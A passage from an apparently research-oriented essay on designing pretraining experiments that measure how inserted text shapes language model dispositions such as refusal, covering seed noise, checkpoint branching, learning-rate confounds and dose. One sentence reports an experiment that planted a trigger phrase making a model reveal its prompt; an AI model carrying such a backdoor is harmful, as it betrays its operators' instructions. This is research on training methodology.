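Here n is the number of pairs, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks, from 1.96 for very many pairs to 4.30 for three.

When Lu and colleagues branched from their checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, the safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 3.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 over three seeds. The standard error is 4.5 / √3, or 2.6, so the interval runs from about −8 to 14. The safety text could have helped a lot, done nothing or made things worse. At the earlier checkpoint, they found a mean reduction of 8.2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.9, that would give an interval of about 6 to 10 and leave little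 doubt about the effect. If the mean and standard deviation at the later checkpoint stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 12 seeds.

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the repeats include, which in this case leaves out the final window of text.

Pairing can make an estimate much more precise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained models on an artificial language of nested brackets before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the control models' average benchmark score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, but the gain from the brackets ranged only from 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a grammar test, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so pairing doesn't help much if the measure itself is unstable.

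Published error bars often show how much a score would change with different test questions, rather than with another training run. For a test of 1,000 questions in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this sampling error was ±3.4 points. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model repeatedly with different seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Adding more test questions would have reduced only the sampling error.

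### How much branches vary

Complete pretraining runs can differ a good deal. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large variation in benchmark accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Much of this variation remained when the researchers kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly followed the same course, apart from some outlier runs. These results are compatible because models can go through the same phases of training and still score differently on a particular benchmark.

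Branches share most of their history, so they should vary less than complete runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a direct estimate of how much they vary. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its training and finished the run three times, each time on a different set of ordinary text. The average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, with accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranging from 63.1% to 64.8%. A researcher who used only that benchmark could have mistaken the 1.7-point difference for an effect of the text.

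Most experiments on dispositions use one test or a few, so the figures for individual benchmarks are probably the better guide to their noise. It would help if researchers routinely finished the control branch several times on different samples of ordinary text, as this experiment did. They would then know how large a difference to expect from text unrelated to the disposition.

### Noise at different checkpoints

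The noise can also depend on when in training a branch starts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed the plasticity window, tested this in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps and started pairs of branches from ten checkpoints. They left one branch of each pair unchanged and shifted the other's weights in a random direction by a hundred-thousandth of their overall size. Both branches then trained on the same batches.

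After 200 steps from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the difference between the two branches' updates was 96% as large as an update itself, so they were moving in nearly unrelated directions. From step 4,000, the difference was only 4%. The contrast was still there after 1,000 steps:

| Comparison of the two branches | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, relative to their size | 0.39–0.40 | Under 0.015 |
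| Positions where the most probable next token differs | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Benchmark answers that stay the same | 87% | 99% |
| Generated texts that stay identical | 0% | 75% |

Despite all this, the average loss changed little, differing by at most 0.06. In one test from step 2,000, the tiny shift changed the model's answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics, yet accuracy was 56.0% in both branches. Each question had two options, so 14 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. Liu, Xie and colleagues explain that the model often has only a slight preference between the options, so a small change can reverse its choice.

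This matters most for experiments that follow a few selected items, such as the 18 sentence pairs for the larger OLMo 2 model, and much less for averages over many items that the researchers did not select. It also means that a noise estimate from one checkpoint may not hold at another. If early branches are noisier and each checkpoint gets the same number of repeats, an effect could be statistically significant at the late checkpoint but not at the early one only because the late estimate is more precise.

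The checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in their place in training. Going by the published schedule, the rate at step 2,000 was nearly four times the rate at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, how far the updates separated correlated at 0.984 with the learning rate and at 0.640 with the sensitivity score that the researchers had designed to predict it. When they compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step and with nearly the same learning rate, the updates separated hardly any further at the checkpoints with higher sensitivity scores.

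Liu, Xie and colleagues argue that the effect does not depend on the speed of training, because a run at 0.8 times the learning rate also had sensitive and stable checkpoints. But that run lowered the rate by the same proportion throughout training, so the early checkpoints still had a much higher rate than the late ones. The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of checkpoint affects noise, but much of the difference between checkpoints may come from the learning rate.

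The effect was also far smaller when the researchers continued training OLMo 2 1B, with a peak learning rate one fortieth of the small model's. After 1,000 steps, the most probable token differed at 2.3% of positions, and accuracy changed by less than 0.75 points on average. A branch from a large, well-trained model at a low learning rate may therefore need fewer repeats than one from an early checkpoint of a small model.

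### The learning rate as a hidden difference

The rule for updating the weights shows why the learning rate can pass for an effect of timing. With the optimizer in these experiments, a variant of Adam, each step computes

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × u

where η is the learning rate, u is the direction of the update, and λ sets how strongly each step shrinks the existing weights. Adam keeps u at a similar scale throughout training, so at a tenth of the peak rate, the same document might move the weights only about a tenth as far.

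Another result from Liu, Xie and colleagues suggests that this matters for data interventions. They continued training OLMo 2 1B for 2,000 steps, then trained two branches from each of three checkpoints on different text for 200 steps. The two branches' most probable next token differed at 13.3% of positions when they started from step 250, 8.7% from step 1,000 and 3.0% from step 2,000.

The most obvious explanation for the model's apparent rapid loss of responsiveness to new data is the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its peak over this period. The relative dose was practically the same at all three checkpoints. The model had also already trained on trillions of tokens, so 2,000 short steps can hardly have changed how firmly its existing knowledge was fixed. However, the researchers ran only one such comparison per checkpoint, and the model was also adapting to a new mix of text.

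Researchers sometimes raise the learning rate again for later training, as Tice and colleagues did for continued pretraining. A late intervention can therefore look strong because the learning rate was high, or weak because it was low.

### Unfinished checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a model whose training ended at that point. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *EvoLM*, a suite of more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained some models on 20 or 40 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate fully by the end. They took other checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion, where the rate was still high. All the models then went through SFT on the same 100,000 examples. The last two columns give the share of mathematics problems that a model solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

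| Tokens seen | Training | Benchmarks before SFT | Easiest mathematics problems after SFT | Next level after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion | Checkpoint of longer run | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion | Complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion | Checkpoint of longer run | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the unfinished checkpoint's learning rate not having declined. The scores in the table are low and each comes from a single model, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the unfinished checkpoint did worse in every comparison.

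Before SFT, the models trained on the same number of tokens were only about 0.3 points apart. After identical SFT, the complete run at 40 billion tokens solved nearly twice as many of the easiest problems as the unfinished checkpoint. This looks like a latent effect, but nobody had altered the data. Researchers who post-train branches from an early checkpoint and compare them with a finished model could easily mistake an effect of the schedule for an effect of the altered text.

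This problem doesn't affect comparisons between branches from the same checkpoint if they follow the same schedule, but it complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, DPO reduced refusal much less in the model trained on 4 trillion tokens than in the one trained on 49 billion. The much longer training could explain this, but so could the more complete decline in the learning rate.

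### Why timing and dose change together

When a fork (the point where the branches separate) comes later in training, the same number of tokens is a smaller share of what the model has already seen. In the fact experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues altered the smaller model's text between steps 1,500 and 2,000 and, separately, between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Both segments lasted 500 steps, but the relative dose was 33% for the first and 20% for the second. For the larger model, 150 steps gave a relative dose of 7.5% at step 2,000 and 5% at step 3,000. A smaller effect from the later intervention might therefore mean that the facts had become harder to influence, or only that the altered text was more diluted.

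Making the later segment longer keeps the relative dose constant, but the later branch then sees more altered text and takes more training steps. If T is the number of tokens before the fork and D is the number in the altered segment, the relative dose is D / T, so changing T must also change either D or D / T. Researchers can only vary T with D fixed, vary it again with D / T fixed, and see which pattern the results follow.

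One way to summarise the results is with the formula

effect = k × Dᵇ / Tᶜ

where k, b and c are numbers that researchers estimate from the experiment. If c is zero, only the number of altered tokens matters. If b and c are equal, only the relative dose matters. If c is larger than b, the effect shrinks with time even at a constant relative dose, which would be the best evidence that the disposition really does become harder to change. The formula can't hold near a ceiling, where a model already refuses or complies almost every time. It would help to measure the log-odds of each response as well as counting the model's choices.

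### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose that researchers train a model with about a billion parameters and fork the run at four points. At each fork they use a fixed dose of 1 billion tokens and a proportional dose of 1%:

| Tokens before the fork | Fixed dose | Relative dose | Proportional dose | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1 billion | 2% | 0.5 billion | 1% |
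| 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | 1 billion | 1% |
| 200 billion | 1 billion | 0.5% | 2 billion | 1% |
| 400 billion | 1 billion | 0.25% | 4 billion | 1% |

If only the relative dose matters, the effect should shrink down the fixed-dose column and stay level down the proportional one. If only the number of tokens matters, the effect should stay level down the fixed-dose column and grow down the proportional one. If the effect shrank down both columns, timing would have an effect beyond dilution.

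The main run would need a constant learning rate after its initial rise, so that every fork starts at the same rate and no branch needs re-warming. Each branch would train on the altered segment at this rate, then on another 5 billion tokens of ordinary text while the rate falls to zero. This gives every branch the same later training and a complete schedule. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did something similar in *Train Once, Answer All*. They followed OLMo 2 1B's original schedule for 90,000 steps, during which the rate stayed roughly constant after its initial rise, then lowered the rate to zero over 10,000 more. As a fair control, they also took the original model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered its rate in the same way.

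At every fork, one control should continue with the original text, and another should train on the same amount of neutral text in a similar style. OpenAI's experiment lacked the second control. Comparison with the first shows the total effect of the replacement, and comparison with the second shows how much of that effect depends on the content.

Researchers would test every branch right after the altered segment, again after the ordinary text, and once more after identical post-training. They should compare each branch only with controls from its own fork, because a model at 400 billion tokens will differ from one at 50 billion in many other ways. If they instead continued every branch to the end of the original run, the effects of the early documents would have to last through far more training than those of the late ones. They would then be studying a different question, which is where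 to put documents for the greatest effect on the finished model.

The fixed and proportional doses coincide at 100 billion tokens, so the design has seven conditions. With three kinds of text and five repeats, it needs 105 branches and about 680 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model of this size on 210 billion tokens in 15 days with eight GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At that speed, the branches would take about 9,400 GPU-hours and the main run another 5,500. The total, about 14,900 GPU-hours without post-training, is less than the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues give for one full run of their 6.9B model.

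All of these branches would still come from a single pretraining run. Repeating a smaller version of the experiment on a second run, perhaps with only the first and last forks, would show whether the pattern depends on the first run's history.

### Many experiments in one training run

Researchers can also save compute by studying several questions in the same run, which is Bordt and Pawelczyk's main proposal. They retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments at once, which together modified 1.8% of the text. In one they inserted facts about invented entities, in another they leaked benchmark answers, and in a third they planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. They started from the original model's initial weights and used the same batches apart from the modified text, so the two training runs differed only in the experiments.

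The results matched the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. The experiments also had little effect on the model overall. Its accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions not used in the experiments was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control.

The approach depends on the experiments not interfering with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the probability distribution of each one's outcome is the same regardless of which others are run. If the experiments are independent, they can estimate the effect of each one by comparing the model trained with all ten to the model trained with none.

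They test whether the experiments interfere with one another by training short branches from a checkpoint. In each branch, they replace about 1% of the text with material from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. The results form a grid with a row for each branch and a column for each outcome. Large values away from the diagonal mean that one experiment affects another's outcome. A further branch with all the material together helps to reveal interactions that the separate branches would miss.

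They checked the method on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference in their own experiments. They consider the method unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which concerns whether a model can reproduce texts it has never seen word for word.

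Dispositions are harder to test this way. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours, and documents about honest AI systems could easily affect a test of refusal. It may not be obvious which behaviours are similar, since even educational text partly protected refusal in the final-window experiment. A short branch without post-training would not have shown this, so a version of the test for dispositions would need to put every branch through the same post-training before measuring outcomes.

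A shared run could still help researchers study timing if they wrote equivalent documents about several fictional AI systems, each with a different name, and added each set at a different point in the run. At the end, they would prompt the model to act as each system in turn. All the results would come from one model, so differences between runs couldn't explain them. Researchers would have to rotate the names across a few runs, in case one name suggests a nicer AI than another, and check that documents about one system don't change how the model plays the others.

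One of the ten experiments suggests another way to measure resistance to change. Every 1,000 steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how well the model knew a set of invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the next stretch of text to keep the model's knowledge close to a target. Researchers could similarly fix the effect and let the dose vary at several forks, recording how many tokens it takes to move a disposition by a chosen amount. If it took many more tokens at the later forks with the same learning rate, the disposition would have become harder to change, even if enough text could still change it.
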